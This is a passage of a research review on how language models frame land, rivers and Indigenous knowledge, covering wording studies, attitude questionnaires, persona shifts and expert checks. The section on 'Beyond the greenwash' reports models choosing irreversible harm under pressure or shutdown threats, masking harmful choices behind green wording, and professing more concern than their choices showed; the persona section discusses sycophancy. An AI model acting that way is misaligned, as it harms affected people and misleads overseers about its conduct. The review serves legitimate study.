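Grasso and Locci conclude that anthropocentric framing appears systematically even in neutral and ecocentric answers. Glossary words do appear under every kind of prompt in all three languages. But Grasso and Locci also say that the Italian neutral answers were closer to the anthropocentric ones than to the ecocentric ones, and even the printed figures show the reverse. The German neutral answers were also closer to the ecocentric ones. The differences between prompts are highly statistically significant, but this adds little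 because the test treats every word as independent, and ten answers to the same prompt repeat many of the same words.

The researchers also find that English is the most human-centred of the three languages. They suggest that the amount of training text, the culture behind it or the structure of the languages could explain this. The study's set-up could also explain some of it. The researchers report a limit on the length of answers only for German and Italian, and a limit cuts off human uses that a model leaves until later. German also joins nouns, so "meat production" is one word, *Fleischproduktion*, and counts once. The German ecocentric prompt asks for an "ökologische" ("ecological") perspective, which a model could take as a request for biology with no view about value. This may be why German has the lowest ecocentric score of the three.

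The quoted answers are better evidence of a tendency than the percentages. The neutral German answers described soil mainly as a basis for food, raw materials, farming and construction, and mountains as places for tourism and sport. The Italian answers called trees resources for timber, fuel and building materials, and associated rivers and the sea with fishing, trade and transport. Grasso and Locci note that biodiversity, where an answer mentioned it, usually came later. If these quotations are typical, GPT-4o's unprompted descriptions of land often favoured the resource view, more consistently in German and Italian than in English. However, the researchers chose the quotations and do not report how many answers followed the pattern.

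### Judging the whole answer

Readers can judge aspects of an answer that checking its words against a glossary would miss. *What Stories Do Language Models Tell About Nature?* (Vallego, Tiernan and colleagues, 2026) proposes five dimensions for judging what a model writes about the environment: how human-centred the text is, whom or what it presents as acting, whether it leaves out effects on non-human life, how it judges growth, and where it places responsibility.

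The invented lithium mine can illustrate the faults such dimensions might pick up, even in answers without words like "meat" or "timber". Writing that "the water table fell" leaves out the company that pumped out the water, which is a matter of agency. Listing the effects on the town but not on the fish omits a non-human impact. Treating a bigger mine as a better one presents growth as good without arguing for it. Telling residents to take shorter showers puts the responsibility on them.

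People, a language model and automated measures of meaning all score the answers. The grading model is "ecosophy aligned", which means it applies a particular ecosophy, a philosophy of how people ought to live with the rest of nature. Vallego and colleagues used the framework to test ChatGPT, DeepSeek and their own model, Ecophora, which is also guided by an ecosophy. Ecophora scored highest in every layer of the evaluation, and the grading model gave it 159 and 142 out of 160.

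This result is little evidence of how good Ecophora's answers would seem to anyone else, because the same team built the model and the test and based both on an ecosophy. An economist could build a judge around rural incomes, train a model to match, and also report a near-perfect score. A very high score could even be a bad sign in an assistant for the general public. If Ecophora gave the mine worker the same ecological story as everyone else, it would have its own default framing, different from GPT-4o's.

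Vallego and colleagues found that automated measures gave different results from judgements of the whole answer, and concluded that a model can use ecological vocabulary without reasoning ecologically. If so, counting words, as the studies of GPT-4o do, is a weak test of framing.

In *AI world models, ecolinguistics, and ecosophical prediction*, Vallego (2026) argues that AI systems inherit from human text both its anthropocentric framings and its omission of what other beings experience. But human text also includes Romantic nature writing, so the framings they inherit are mixed.

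### Older chatbots on environmental problems

In the *Environmental Research Letters* paper *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?*, Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues studied what chatbots say about the causes of environmental challenges and the remedies for them. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant and Claude 2. All four are now several generations old, so the results describe older models, but the study is unusually broad.

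Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), a magazine article about the work, describes the method. The researchers wrote 14 prompts about the definition, evidence, causes, consequences and possible solutions of an environmental problem. One asked "who is most responsible for" the problem, and a follow-up asked for specific names. They applied the prompts to nine problems: deforestation, soil degradation, water scarcity, air pollution, climate change, biodiversity loss and, at sea, acidification, shrinking fisheries and plastic waste. Three researchers each put every question to every chatbot, producing 1,512 answers. The team coded the answers for kinds of bias, using a list they had compiled from earlier research, and counted how often particular words occurred.

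The chatbots tended to suggest cautious remedies. Van der Ven was surprised at how often they recommended public awareness and education, despite what he calls overwhelming evidence that awareness doesn't work. Their answers focused mainly on governments, said less about businesses and overlooked investors. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven adds that the chatbots avoided proposing to dismantle colonialism or rethink endless economic growth, and that nearly all the answers omitted the term "environmental justice". The newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones.

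The chatbots in the study often mentioned that climate change and biodiversity loss threaten Indigenous groups, but they relied on numbers from Western science and played down local and Indigenous knowledge. As a result, Indigenous people appeared mostly as victims and seldom as people who know something about a place. The same happened to the Traditional Owner in the mine example, when the default answer listed her spring among the harms to limit. Counting uses of the word "Indigenous" would have missed this problem, and might have made the chatbots look inclusive.

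A chatbot can say that particular families hold Indigenous knowledge without reciting that knowledge. Given the rule "always ask", including more of it would not always improve an answer.

Whether caution is a bias depends on the standard. Van der Ven writes that modest remedies are drastically out of step with the time left to avert environmental crises. A chatbot that says awareness campaigns will stop deforestation is factually wrong if the evidence is against it. But the case for ending economic growth or dismantling colonialism rests partly on values, and a supporter of careful logging could just as fairly call a chatbot biased for urging either. An answer about the causes of deforestation that never mentions colonial land-taking is harder to defend, because the land-taking is historical fact. The prompts also asked about problems and could be answered without saying what a forest is,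 so a chatbot could give the same list of solutions whether its answers reflected the resource view or the wilderness ideal.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full study on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is Earth Hero's *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?*, an informal test of seven newer chatbots that covers only climate change. All seven named greenhouse gas emissions and burning fossil fuels as the main causes, and they offered similar solutions, such as renewable energy, efficiency and carbon capture. None directly addressed how quickly emissions would have to fall by 2030. These answers agree with van der Ven's finding about incremental remedies, but Earth Hero did not test what the newer models write about Indigenous knowledge or colonialism.

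*Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*, an announcement from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes research there on how chatbot text deals with debates about justice in conservation. The neglect in the title resembles what van der Ven's team found, and it concerns a subject closer to land.

### What the coding leaves out

Every coding scheme needs a standard for a good answer, and these studies use an ecological one. Grasso and Locci say so openly, basing their choice of glossary terms on the ecosophy that ecolinguists share. They hold that viewing nature as a resource has contributed to ecological disaster, and that language makes that view seem normal. Someone who accepts this will want to know how often a model repeats that view. But none of the wording studies measured whether people who read human-centred answers go on to treat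 land differently. Calling "soil supports agriculture" biased also sides with the ecologist over the farmer, for whom the phrase is a plain description of soil.

Human-centred wording is also compatible with strict protection. A family downstream of the mine might oppose it because they drink from the river and their cattle need the water. Their argument would score as highly anthropocentric because it is entirely about human use, but it would still be an argument for leaving the aquifer alone. Hupont, Wainer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Synocene, Beyond the Anthropocene* that people with anthropocentric and ecocentric attitudes may both want to protect the environment, for different reasons.

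GPT-4 also answered a questionnaire that separately scores ecocentric attitudes, which favor protecting nature for its own sake, and anthropocentric attitudes, which favor protecting it for people. On a scale up to 100, the model averaged 74.76 for ecocentric attitudes, 74.48 for anthropocentric ones, and only 31.29 for antipathetic ones, which dismiss environmental concern. If ecocentric and anthropocentric attitudes were opposite ends of one scale, the model could not have scored high on both.

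The larger problem for this report is that an anthropocentric-to-ecocentric scale has no place for relational duties. In the terms of the IPBES typology, the scale contrasts instrumental with intrinsic value and omits relational value.

| View | Sentence | Likely coding |
|---|---|---|
| Land as kin | "This river is our grandmother, so our fishing must never harm her." | Human-centred, because of "fishing" |
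| Resource view | "This river supports our fishing, so we must not overuse it." | Human-centred, because of "fishing" |
| Wilderness ideal | "This river runs free, and people should leave it alone." | Nature-centred, because nothing matches |

The kinship and resource sentences get the same result, although their reasons differ and could lead to different decisions about a dam. Only the wilderness sentence gets a low anthropocentrism score. A developer who trained a model to lower that score might therefore teach it to leave people out of the landscape, which is Cronon's main complaint about the wilderness ideal.

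The wilderness ideal does not always score well either. The glossary includes "leisure" and "skiing", and Grasso and colleagues treat a reference to "recreational opportunities" in the mountains as human-centred. Many of the people who most want to keep mountains wild first went there to walk or ski. The hiker's reasons for loving the gorge could score at either end of the scale, depending on whether he talked about the gorge itself or about his winters there.

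A small test of image captions raises the same problem. Hupont and colleagues gave photographs from an Irish forest to BLIP, a model that describes pictures. It described the moss and trees along an empty path, but when a woman stood in the same scene, the caption became "a woman walking through a forest". In another photograph, a distant figure was the subject of the caption despite filling less than 0.5% of the frame. Hupont and colleagues see this as anthropocentric bias, and it is fair to object that the moss and trees were left out. But mentioning a person in a forest is a fault only if the forest is the real subject and the person is not part of it, and Daly Pulkara saw people's care as part of what made country healthy.

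Ecolinguists might reply that their ideal is not empty land. Grasso and Locci say that verbs such as "protect" and "support" in ecocentric answers reflect a relational view of nature, based on mutual dependence. That brings the ideal closer to kinship than a simple contrast between use and intrinsic value would. But mutual dependence among species differs from a particular family's duty to a particular spring. A model could write warmly about interdependence in every answer without ever mentioning that someone has authority over the place.

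A wording score also describes only the answers that the researchers collected. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of whether models' ecologically sound decisions hold up under pressure, warns that a score based on behaviour does not establish how deeply a model holds a disposition. Outside researchers can study only the behaviour of leading models whose internal workings companies keep private. Questionnaires, as in *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), can make models look greener than these word counts do. The wording of answers also shifted when vom Scheidt (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *When AI Talks About Nature*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 five ideological framings before asking about biodiversity.

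None of these studies compares all three views of land, and there may be no published study that does. Such a study would have to code duties to a place, and the people who hold them, separately from both use and untouched nature. The wording studies show only that GPT-4o often described rivers, soil and trees by their uses without being asked to, and they did not measure how often it described them as kin.

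## What models answer on questionnaires, and how easily it shifts

A model may describe a river by its uses and still answer "agree" to the statement that people should protect rivers. Pollsters and psychologists measure attitudes by asking people how far they agree with a fixed list of statements, and researchers now give the same lists to language models. Many people have already answered them, so researchers can compare models with humans, which the studies of wording could not do. But the answers cover only the views on the list, so the choice of statements matters a great deal when the subject is land.

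### Thirty-one models and a German survey

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Stefanie Kunkel, Tilman Hartwig and colleagues gave 31 models part of a survey of environmental awareness that the German government has commissioned every two years since 1996. The 2024 round had a representative sample of 2,552 adults. Two of the five researchers work at the German Environment Agency, one of the bodies responsible for the survey.

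The models included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, along with 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers dropped eight others because five failed simple factual tests, such as saying whether Paris is in Spain, and three changed their answers when the options were reordered.

The core of the test is 17 statements. Seven measure affect, or how strongly people react to environmental problems, for example whether deforestation and plastic in the oceans outrage them. The other ten measure what the survey calls cognition, or how people think about environmental questions, for example whether growth has natural limits. Kunkel and colleagues turned the answers to each set into an index from 0 to 10, where 10 is the greenest.

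Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both indices, and four scored below it on both. Twenty-two models fell within one standard deviation of the average, a range that includes about 68% of Germans. So the typical model was somewhat greener than the typical German, but many Germans hold views just as green. The researchers found no clear link with a model's size or country of origin.

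The affect scores are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model to judge the statements by the best information available to it and to reply with a single number. A German who agrees that missed climate targets make her angry is reporting a feeling, but a model's agreement under these instructions might show only that it rated the targets as important. Three Claude models and GPT-4.1 scored very high on cognition but rather low on affect, perhaps because they accepted claims about the environment but not statements that they had emotions. The instructions also said that the user lived in a two-person household in a large German city, so even the baseline scores come from answers to a particular kind of user.

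### What the seventeen statements leave out

None of the 17 statements is about kinship with a place or a duty to that place. The closest says that everyone is responsible for leaving future generations an environment worth living in, but people owe that duty to their descendants, and it covers the environment in general. No statement says that people should leave nature alone. The table lists three of the statements, shortened, with an answer that someone with each view of land could reasonably give.

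| Statement | Land as kin | Resource view | Wilderness ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use more than can grow back | Agree: taking too much breaks a duty | Agree: the catch has to last | Agree: less taking leaves more land alone |
| Deforestation outrages me | Agree: someone has harmed family | Agree: someone has wasted a forest that could have supplied timber for good | Agree: someone has spoiled a wild place |
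| We need more growth, even if it harms the environment | Disagree: kin are not a price to pay | Disagree: the living depends on the land | Disagree: wild places are already scarce |

All three would get the same green score, although they could disagree completely about the lithium mine. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers support environmental protection, but not which view of land those answers reflect.

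Kunkel and colleagues also wrote some statements that come closer to the difference. One says that the value of ecosystems is measured by their economic benefits, and another that ecosystems have an inherent value worth billions in investment. These separate instrumental from intrinsic value, though again nothing covers relational value. The answers about large sums were unreliable, and the researchers warn against reading much into them. The same model's figure for preserving ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question was in billions or trillions.

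The questionnaire in vom Scheidt's thesis comes closer to measuring two of the three views. Fourteen statements measure Preservation, the belief that people should protect nature from human use and alteration, which is close to the wilderness ideal. Another ten measure Utilisation, the belief that nature is there for human purposes, which resembles the resource view without its emphasis on care. With no assigned role, both models tested leaned towards preservation. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.40 for Preservation and 2.11 for Utilisation, and GPT-4o averaged 3.04 and 2.36.

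Even this questionnaire has no category that fits the people April Bright described, who look after country by burning grassland in the right season. Their burning both alters and preserves nature, but the questionnaire counts "altering nature" towards Utilisation.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested more general beliefs, which are closer to the idea of Country. They gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists use to study people's beliefs about the world. Five of the items measure whether a person sees the world as alive, meaning animate and intentional, or as mechanical and indifferent. The models scored below the average of 5,171 adults on all four of the questionnaire's scales, and the gap was largest on the scale for seeing the world as alive.

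The researchers also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The version trained only to predict text scored within the human range for seeing the world as alive. The version Meta trained further as an assistant scored significantly lower, so the further training seems to have moved this model's default away from seeing the world as alive. One pair of models is weak evidence, and a person can regard a spring as an ancestor without believing that the universe has intentions. But an assistant that leans towards seeing the world as mechanical may be more likely to treat what the Traditional Owner says about her spring as her feeling rather than a description of the spring.

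A second questionnaire in the same study has 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and the world. All eight models chose harmony with nature as the right relationship between people and the natural world. No human scores exist for this questionnaire, so it is unknown whether people would have agreed less. A forester, a hiker and an Elder could also each accept the word "harmony" and mean something different by it. The models disagreed with one another about whether tradition is a source of knowledge. This disagreement probably matters more for how they would treat a family's knowledge of its river.

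### When the user says who they are

A default matters less if it changes as soon as a user gives some personal detail. To see how far it shifts, Kunkel and colleagues repeated the 17 statements with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1. They used six professional roles: a sustainability manager, the chief financial officer (CFO) of a large corporation, an employee of a group campaigning for social and environmental justice, an economically liberal politician, a technology start-up founder, and a scientist.

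Each role came either as a persona prompt, which has the model answer as that person ("You are the CFO of a large corporation"), or as a statement that identifies only the person asking ("I am the CFO of a large corporation").

The researchers treated each pair of index scores as a point on a chart, with affect on one axis and cognition on the other. They then measured the straight-line distance between the point for the model's baseline answers and the point for its answers with a role:

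distance = √[(change in affect)² + (change in cognition)²]

Suppose a model first scores 8 on both indices, then 7 for affect and 6 for cognition when the user claims to be a CFO. The changes are 1 and 2, so the distance is √5, or about 2.2. Averaging the distances for the six roles gives one figure for each model and wording.

| Model | Average shift after "You are..." | Average shift after "I am..." | Average distance from real Germans who hold the stated views |
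|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 2.25 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 2.29 |

Claude's shift of 1.93 is large, given that the baseline scores of all 31 models lay between about 6 and 10. Claude was also the only one of the three models to shift more when the user claimed an identity than when the model was asked to play one. GPT-5.2 shifted less than half as much as either of the others when the user claimed an identity.

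An average distance counts shifts in both directions, so it does not show whether scores rose or fell. In general, the economically liberal politician lowered a model's scores and the campaigner raised them, while the CFO and the founder had smaller effects, often downwards.

Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in another of the study's measures, which compares the midpoint of all the "You are" answers with the midpoint of all the "I am" answers. For GPT-5.2 these midpoints are only 0.10 apart, and the researchers conclude that wording matters least for this model. But its average shift was 1.28 with one wording and 0.74 with the other, so the wording did affect how far individual roles moved its answers.

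The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the user stated an outlook, for example that the ecological crisis is not that dramatic and politicians should attend to ordinary people's needs. The outlooks match five groups that the German survey identifies, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of real people in the group. Even Grok, the most accurate, missed by nearly two points on average. The models changed their answers to suit the user, but the new answers often differed noticeably from what people with that outlook think.

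Giving a model a role unrelated to nature can also shift its answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the sentence "You are a tax accountant" moved models towards a human-centred view of the living world. Calling the model a philosopher or an AI agent changed fewer of its answers overall.

When vom Scheidt told models to impersonate someone with right-wing political views, their preferences reversed. GPT-4.1's Preservation score fell from 3.40 to 2.16 and its Utilisation score rose from 2.11 to 3.20. GPT-4o changed in the same way. The models were following an explicit instruction to play a part, so the result shows that they can express either attitude. It also means we can infer little from a single baseline score about what a model will say in a product where the developer has given it a persona.

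### Sycophancy or respect for the user's framework

Kunkel and colleagues count any shift after "I am..." as a sign of sycophancy. Whether that is fair depends partly on what the user has revealed. Some CFOs are keen conservationists, so a model that expresses less concern about nature when told the user is a CFO is guessing at the user's opinions, just as it would be if it assumed that a Traditional Owner opposed every mine. In the test with five German groups, the users stated their opinions outright, and taking those into account is much closer to steerable pluralism.

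Whether a model should adapt its answer to the user also depends on the statement. Two of the 17 are largely factual. One says that climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany, and the other says that people greatly exaggerate its consequences. The user's identity has no bearing on whether either is true. Another statement says that everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. This is a question of value, so a model could start from the user's premises.

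The indices average factual statements with value statements. A shift of 1.93 could therefore come from a model that changes only its answers about values, as a thoughtful adviser might, or from one that changes its factual answers, for example by telling a CFO that climate change is overblown. The second model would be dangerous to rely on. Scoring the factual statements separately would help distinguish the two.

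The questionnaire format makes the problem worse. When a model may reply only with a number, it cannot include a condition such as "if lasting jobs matter most to you, then..." or add an unwelcome consequence, so a reader cannot tell reasoning within a framework from flattery. If the number is lower after "I am a CFO", the model might have changed its own assessment, or it might be answering as it expects the CFO would.

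For the same reason, GPT-5.2's small shift is not automatically better than Claude's large one. A model whose answers never shifted would avoid sycophancy, but it would also give the Traditional Owner the same answer as the mining company. The small shift fits OpenAI's rule against guessing what a user wants to hear, though the experiment cannot show that the rule caused it.

### Environment or growth

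Researchers comparing many countries usually use the World Values Survey, which asks people about politics, family, religion and much else. Its latest round covers 66 countries and territories, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and translations into over 50 languages, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

One of its questions, Q111, is relevant to land and asks people to choose between two statements. The first gives priority to protecting the environment, even if that slows economic growth and leads to some job losses. The second gives priority to growth and jobs, even if the environment suffers to some extent.

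Researchers who adapt the survey for models sometimes drop or change this question. *Self-Alignment* (2024) left out the whole category of economic values, which includes Q111, because its questions did not fit the test's format. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) kept the wording but split it into two agree-or-disagree questions. This changes what the item measures, because a model can now agree with both without ranking them.

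Larger tests often combine many subjects. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models 101 questions from the survey to see whether naming a country brings their answers closer to that country's. A good match across all 101 questions would be weak evidence of a good match on any one of them. A model could match Kenya on religion and family, for example, and still be wrong about what Kenyans think of forests.

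*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used a question from a South Korean survey of 3,008 people that offered a choice between the environment and growth. In the survey, 68% put the environment first. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol chose the environment every time when it had no persona. When the researchers had it answer as 640 Korean citizens, 90% of the answers still favoured the environment, so most of the Koreans who put growth first had no counterpart among the simulated citizens. This agrees with the German finding that models tend to be greener than the public, and extends it to a much newer model.

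Answers to other environmental questions in the same study were far less stable. On a question about climate strategy, the first option made up 1% of answers without a persona and 97% with detailed personas, while 70% of real Koreans chose it. On a question about climate technology, the first option's share fell from 100% to 12%, compared with 51% among Koreans. A researcher who had tried only one of these set-ups would have reported a firm opinion on each question.

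*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) includes a sample answer that shows how a model might arrive at a national view. Asked about the environment-first statement in relation to Pakistan, the model replied that Pakistan is known for balancing development with environmental protection, so most people there would probably agree. It inferred Pakistanis' opinions from their country's supposed reputation. It also added that its answer did not reflect the views of real people.

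Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, looked for national views without naming any country. They prompted each model in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, asked it to imagine a researcher interviewing ten citizens on a topic, and counted how many of the invented citizens were in favour. They then compared those shares with survey results for countries where people speak the language.

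The six models, which included GPT-4o and are now old, did not match any country closely. The best scores were around 0.4, where 1 would mean that the model and the country ranked topics by support in the same order. A model's skill in a language did not reliably improve the match. Five of the six models came closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, but none did in Portuguese. The models also gave inconsistent answers when the researchers reworded a topic, and consistency predicted a good match better than language skill did.

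Rystrøm and colleagues name the environment as one of their six themes, but they give it no separate score. They count 35 topics, but their published list has only 32, none of them environmental. The study is therefore evidence about how well a language brings out local values in general, but not about how these models would answer questions about nature in Danish or Portuguese. Its method also couldn't distinguish the Traditional Owner from the miner and the hiker, because all three write in English. National figures can hide her people's views in any language.

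Q111 leaves out most of what the three people at the river disagree about. The lithium would go into batteries, which can replace the burning of oil, so a person who puts the environment first could support the mine or oppose it. A worker who lives off cattle or fish needs a healthy river to keep his job, but he has to rank one above the other to answer. The Traditional Owner has a duty to the spring, which is different from a preference about how fast the economy should grow. Neither statement mentions who has the right to decide, so a government that evicts people from a forest to make a park also counts as putting the environment first.

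### Stated attitudes and choices

People often express greener views than they act on, and something similar may be true of models. When Kunkel and colleagues asked how much it should cost to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide, most models named between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency puts the damage from a tonne at 300 euros. Eleven models named 100 euros or less, roughly what companies pay for permits in the European Union. The sums were also only weakly related to the models' scores for affect and cognition.

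*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compares models' statements about animals with their choices more directly. It tested seven models for speciesism, or discrimination against a being because of its species. One test used a scale of six statements, such as that humans have the right to use animals however they want, scored from 1 to 7, with higher scores indicating more speciesism. The models scored from 1.8 (DeepSeek-R1) to 3.3 (Llama 4 Maverick), while American adults averaged about 3.6.

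The second test described two sinking boats, only one of which could be saved. In some versions one boat held a single person and the other held up to 100 dogs or pigs. The models nearly always saved the person, even against 100 animals. Adults favoured humans less strongly than the models did, and children aged five to nine less strongly still. This reversed the result on the scale, where the models had looked kinder to animals than people did.

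The two results need not conflict, since someone can reject the idea that people may do as they like with animals and still save a human from drowning. A third test described a human and a chimpanzee dying of the same illness, with medicine for only one. When the two had equal mental capacities, no model showed a preference, while human participants preferred the human. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacity, five of the seven models favoured it. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may give more weight to mental capacity than to species. They also warn that these published questionnaires were probably in the models' training data, so the models could have learned which answers sound ethical. That would improve their scores on the scale without affecting their choices.

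These tests reveal more about models' views of animals than of land. The dogs and pigs are in a boat, away from any place and from anyone responsible for them. If models do rank beings by mental capacity, that ranking offers little basis for giving weight to a tree or a spring, whatever duties people owe to it. Another part of the study counts hunting as a form of speciesism, using the example of someone who enjoys the thrill of shooting pheasants. The researchers deliberately limited the study to attitudes common in the English-speaking West, so it does not include a person who hunts an animal and also regards it as kin.

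The choices in *Beyond the greenwash* are closer to decisions about land. Trent Northen and Mingxun Wang asked models to make operational decisions under six levels of pressure, with 22 scenarios at each level. In each scenario, one option benefited everyone and another did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. The levels, in increasing order, were no pressure, a performance target, an order to treat one measure as all that counts, a threat to shut the model down, an instruction to ignore side effects, and maximum pressure.

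They first tested a version of Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model. They describe it as untrained because it had not had their own extra training, but its developer had already trained it to follow instructions. The model never chose irreversible harm at the two lowest levels. Of the 22 scenarios, it chose such harm in two at the third level, three at the fourth, and 14 (64%) and 17 (77%) at the two highest.

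The big jump came when the instructions said to ignore side effects. The model was therefore partly obeying an order, and the result shows how readily it put that order above its usual caution. This is a realistic concern for a product such as the mining company's information assistant, where the company writes the instructions. In another test, Northen and Wang told the model to open every answer with warm words about sustainability but base its decisions on near-term business figures. It then chose irreversible harm in 91% of the scenarios with no other pressure, though a study of its wording might have rated those answers as pro-environmental.

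Northen and Wang count the welfare of people, the living world and AI systems, and an irreversible choice could damage any of the three, so not all of the harm was to nature. They keep the scenarios private to prevent developers from training models on them, which means outsiders can't check how many involved a river or a forest.

The same model did much better after further training on documents about outcomes that benefit all three. At maximum pressure, three retrained versions chose harm in 5%, 18% and 32% of the scenarios, and the version with the heaviest training did worst. Northen and Wang's organisation, Bioaligned Labs, produced both the retrained models and the test. It could easily have built the same assumptions into the training documents and the test, so the improvement needs confirmation from a test that someone else has designed.

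Northen and Wang also tested 21 models that companies offer to developers. The models scored from 0 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 means never choosing harm and 1 means always choosing it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 0, but the researchers caution that using Claude models to prepare the study may have given that family an advantage. Eleven of the 21 models gave a usable rating of how much they cared about welfare, and six of these claimed much more concern than their choices showed. Whatever the exact ranking, a model's professed concern for nature is a poor predictor of what it will do when its instructions conflict with that concern.

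### Why the same model can look green and human-centred

In vom Scheidt's questionnaire, GPT-4o favoured preserving nature over using it, while Grasso and colleagues found that it often described nature in terms of its uses to humans. These results are compatible. The family downstream of the mine, who want to protect the river because they drink from it, would give both kinds of answer.

A model can endorse a statement it would never have brought up itself, so questionnaires and open questions measure different things. A questionnaire records whether the model endorses a ready-made statement on an obviously environmental subject. An open question, such as "What are rivers for?", shows what the model chooses to mention from hundreds of true things it could say.

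The two sets of scores also differ in their standard of comparison. The German scores are green relative to those of 2,552 Germans, while the glossary scores have no human benchmark. If those Germans had been asked to write a paragraph about what rivers are for, even the greenest of them might have started with drinking water too.

Training could widen the gap. Northen and Wang think that developers teach their models some environmental ethics, and that models therefore protect living things when a dilemma is obvious. A plain description of soil or a mountain presents no dilemma, so the model may write about it the way people usually do. This explanation is plausible, but no study has tested it by following one model through its training.

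How someone words a question about a real place may determine which tendency the model shows. If the miner asks what the river is used for, he will probably get a list of uses. If he asks whether it is right to drain the spring, he may get an answer closer to those on the questionnaires, with a good deal about protection. No one has measured whether the model would mention in either case that the spring has a family.

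A model's agreement with pro-environmental statements doesn't show which view of land its advice reflects. Three assistants could strongly agree that the river deserves protection. One might then recommend limiting pumping so that the water lasts for cattle and crops, and another might recommend a reserve where nobody may live or fish. The third might recommend meeting with the people responsible for the spring before anyone draws up a plan.

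## What specialists found when they checked answers about Indigenous land

Word counts and questionnaires show how a model tends to write about nature, but not whether its statements about a particular river or people are right. A specialist who knows the place can check those statements and notice what an answer leaves out, such as a court case or a rule about who may visit a shrine.

### Land rights in Canada and forests in Brazil

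The broadest check comes from the Media and Journalism Research Center. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested eight chatbots on two sensitive topics in each of 15 countries. They used the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok available during 2025. Most of the topics have little to do with land, but one of Canada's was Indigenous sovereignty and land rights, and one of Brazil's was environmental damage and policy in the Amazon rainforest, the Cerrado savanna and the Pantanal wetland.

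For each pair, a specialist wrote or verified a one-paragraph description as a baseline. A different group of experts asked the chatbots short, neutral questions in English and local languages. Using the baseline as a guide, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on neutrality (no advocacy), factuality, balance (fair treatment of the relevant sides) and tone (a restrained, professional style). The overall score is the average of the four. An answer could therefore get only 2 for balance and still average 4, if it got 5 for neutrality, 5 for tone and 4 for factuality.

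Canada averaged 4.25 for factuality. Brazil averaged 4.38, tied with Egypt for the highest, and also scored highest for balance, at 4.12. On Canadian land rights, the chatbots correctly identified treaties, conflicts over resources, and the legacy of the residential schools, which took Indigenous children from their families. Some were more specific than others about recent court cases, particular First Nations and campaigns for the return of land. Missing details matter to someone asking about one river, because a treaty right belongs to a specific nation.

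These scores are a weaker measure of how chatbots handle land than they seem, because each country's average combines both of its topics. Answers about Quebec's language laws count as much towards Canada's score as answers about treaties. Dragomir and colleagues discuss no individual answer about the Amazon, the Cerrado or the Pantanal, so Brazil's high scores don't show whether the chatbots described the forest as a home, a resource or a wilderness.

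The averages also seem to rest on few scores. Every country average the evaluators quote for a single quality is, after rounding, a multiple of 1/16. This pattern would appear if each of eight chatbots received one whole-number score on each of two topics. If so, Brazil's lead over Canada in factuality is a total of two points across 16 scores, even though the evaluators used hundreds of prompts per topic.

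Across all 30 pairs, Grok had the highest average (4.59), followed by Gemini (4.35), ChatGPT (4.10), Perplexity (4.03), DeepSeek (3.78) and Meta AI (3.63). These averages include topics such as elections and hospitals, so the chatbot with the highest average may not be the best on land.

The scoring also favours a detached style. First Nations never signed treaties covering most of British Columbia. An answer saying that the government took this land without agreement would be accurate, but an evaluator could mark it down as advocacy. Detachment can hide a dispute. Many people in West Papua want independence from Indonesia, and local reporting is full of allegations of abuses by security forces and exploitation of resources. Chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" there and did not fully convey these allegations. Dragomir and colleagues think chatbots resort to such phrases when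 the documentation is local or scattered.

### Sámi land and Nordic industry

The wording of a question can determine whether Indigenous people appear in the answer at all. In *Whose story wins?*, Pelevina and Mervaala (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. Pelevina works on communication at the University of Vaasa, and Mervaala works at the Finnish Environment Institute. They asked each question in Finnish, Swedish and English, first in August 2025 and then, with new questions, between November 2025 and January 2026. They examined whose perspective dominated the answers and did not compare the answers with a fixed baseline, so their findings concern slant more than accuracy.

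One question was about the most central colonialist actors in the Nordic countries or the Arctic. The chatbots associated Norway, Sweden and Finland with the forced assimilation of the Sámi, the Indigenous people whose homeland, Sápmi, stretches across the north of those countries and into Russia. They also named the Lutheran church and sometimes mining companies. None denied or played down the existence of this history. DeepSeek gave the most detail and was the only one to mention groups that had resisted.

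Other answers were vaguer. Mistral's chatbot referred to "long-lasting consequences", and ChatGPT sometimes added that Nordic colonial influence was "relatively limited compared to other European powers". That is fair as a comparison of overseas empires, but it leaves out how much land the Sámi lost. The answers mostly listed what states had done and seldom gave the Sámi's own view. Van der Ven's team had found the same pattern in older chatbots, which presented Indigenous people mainly as victims.

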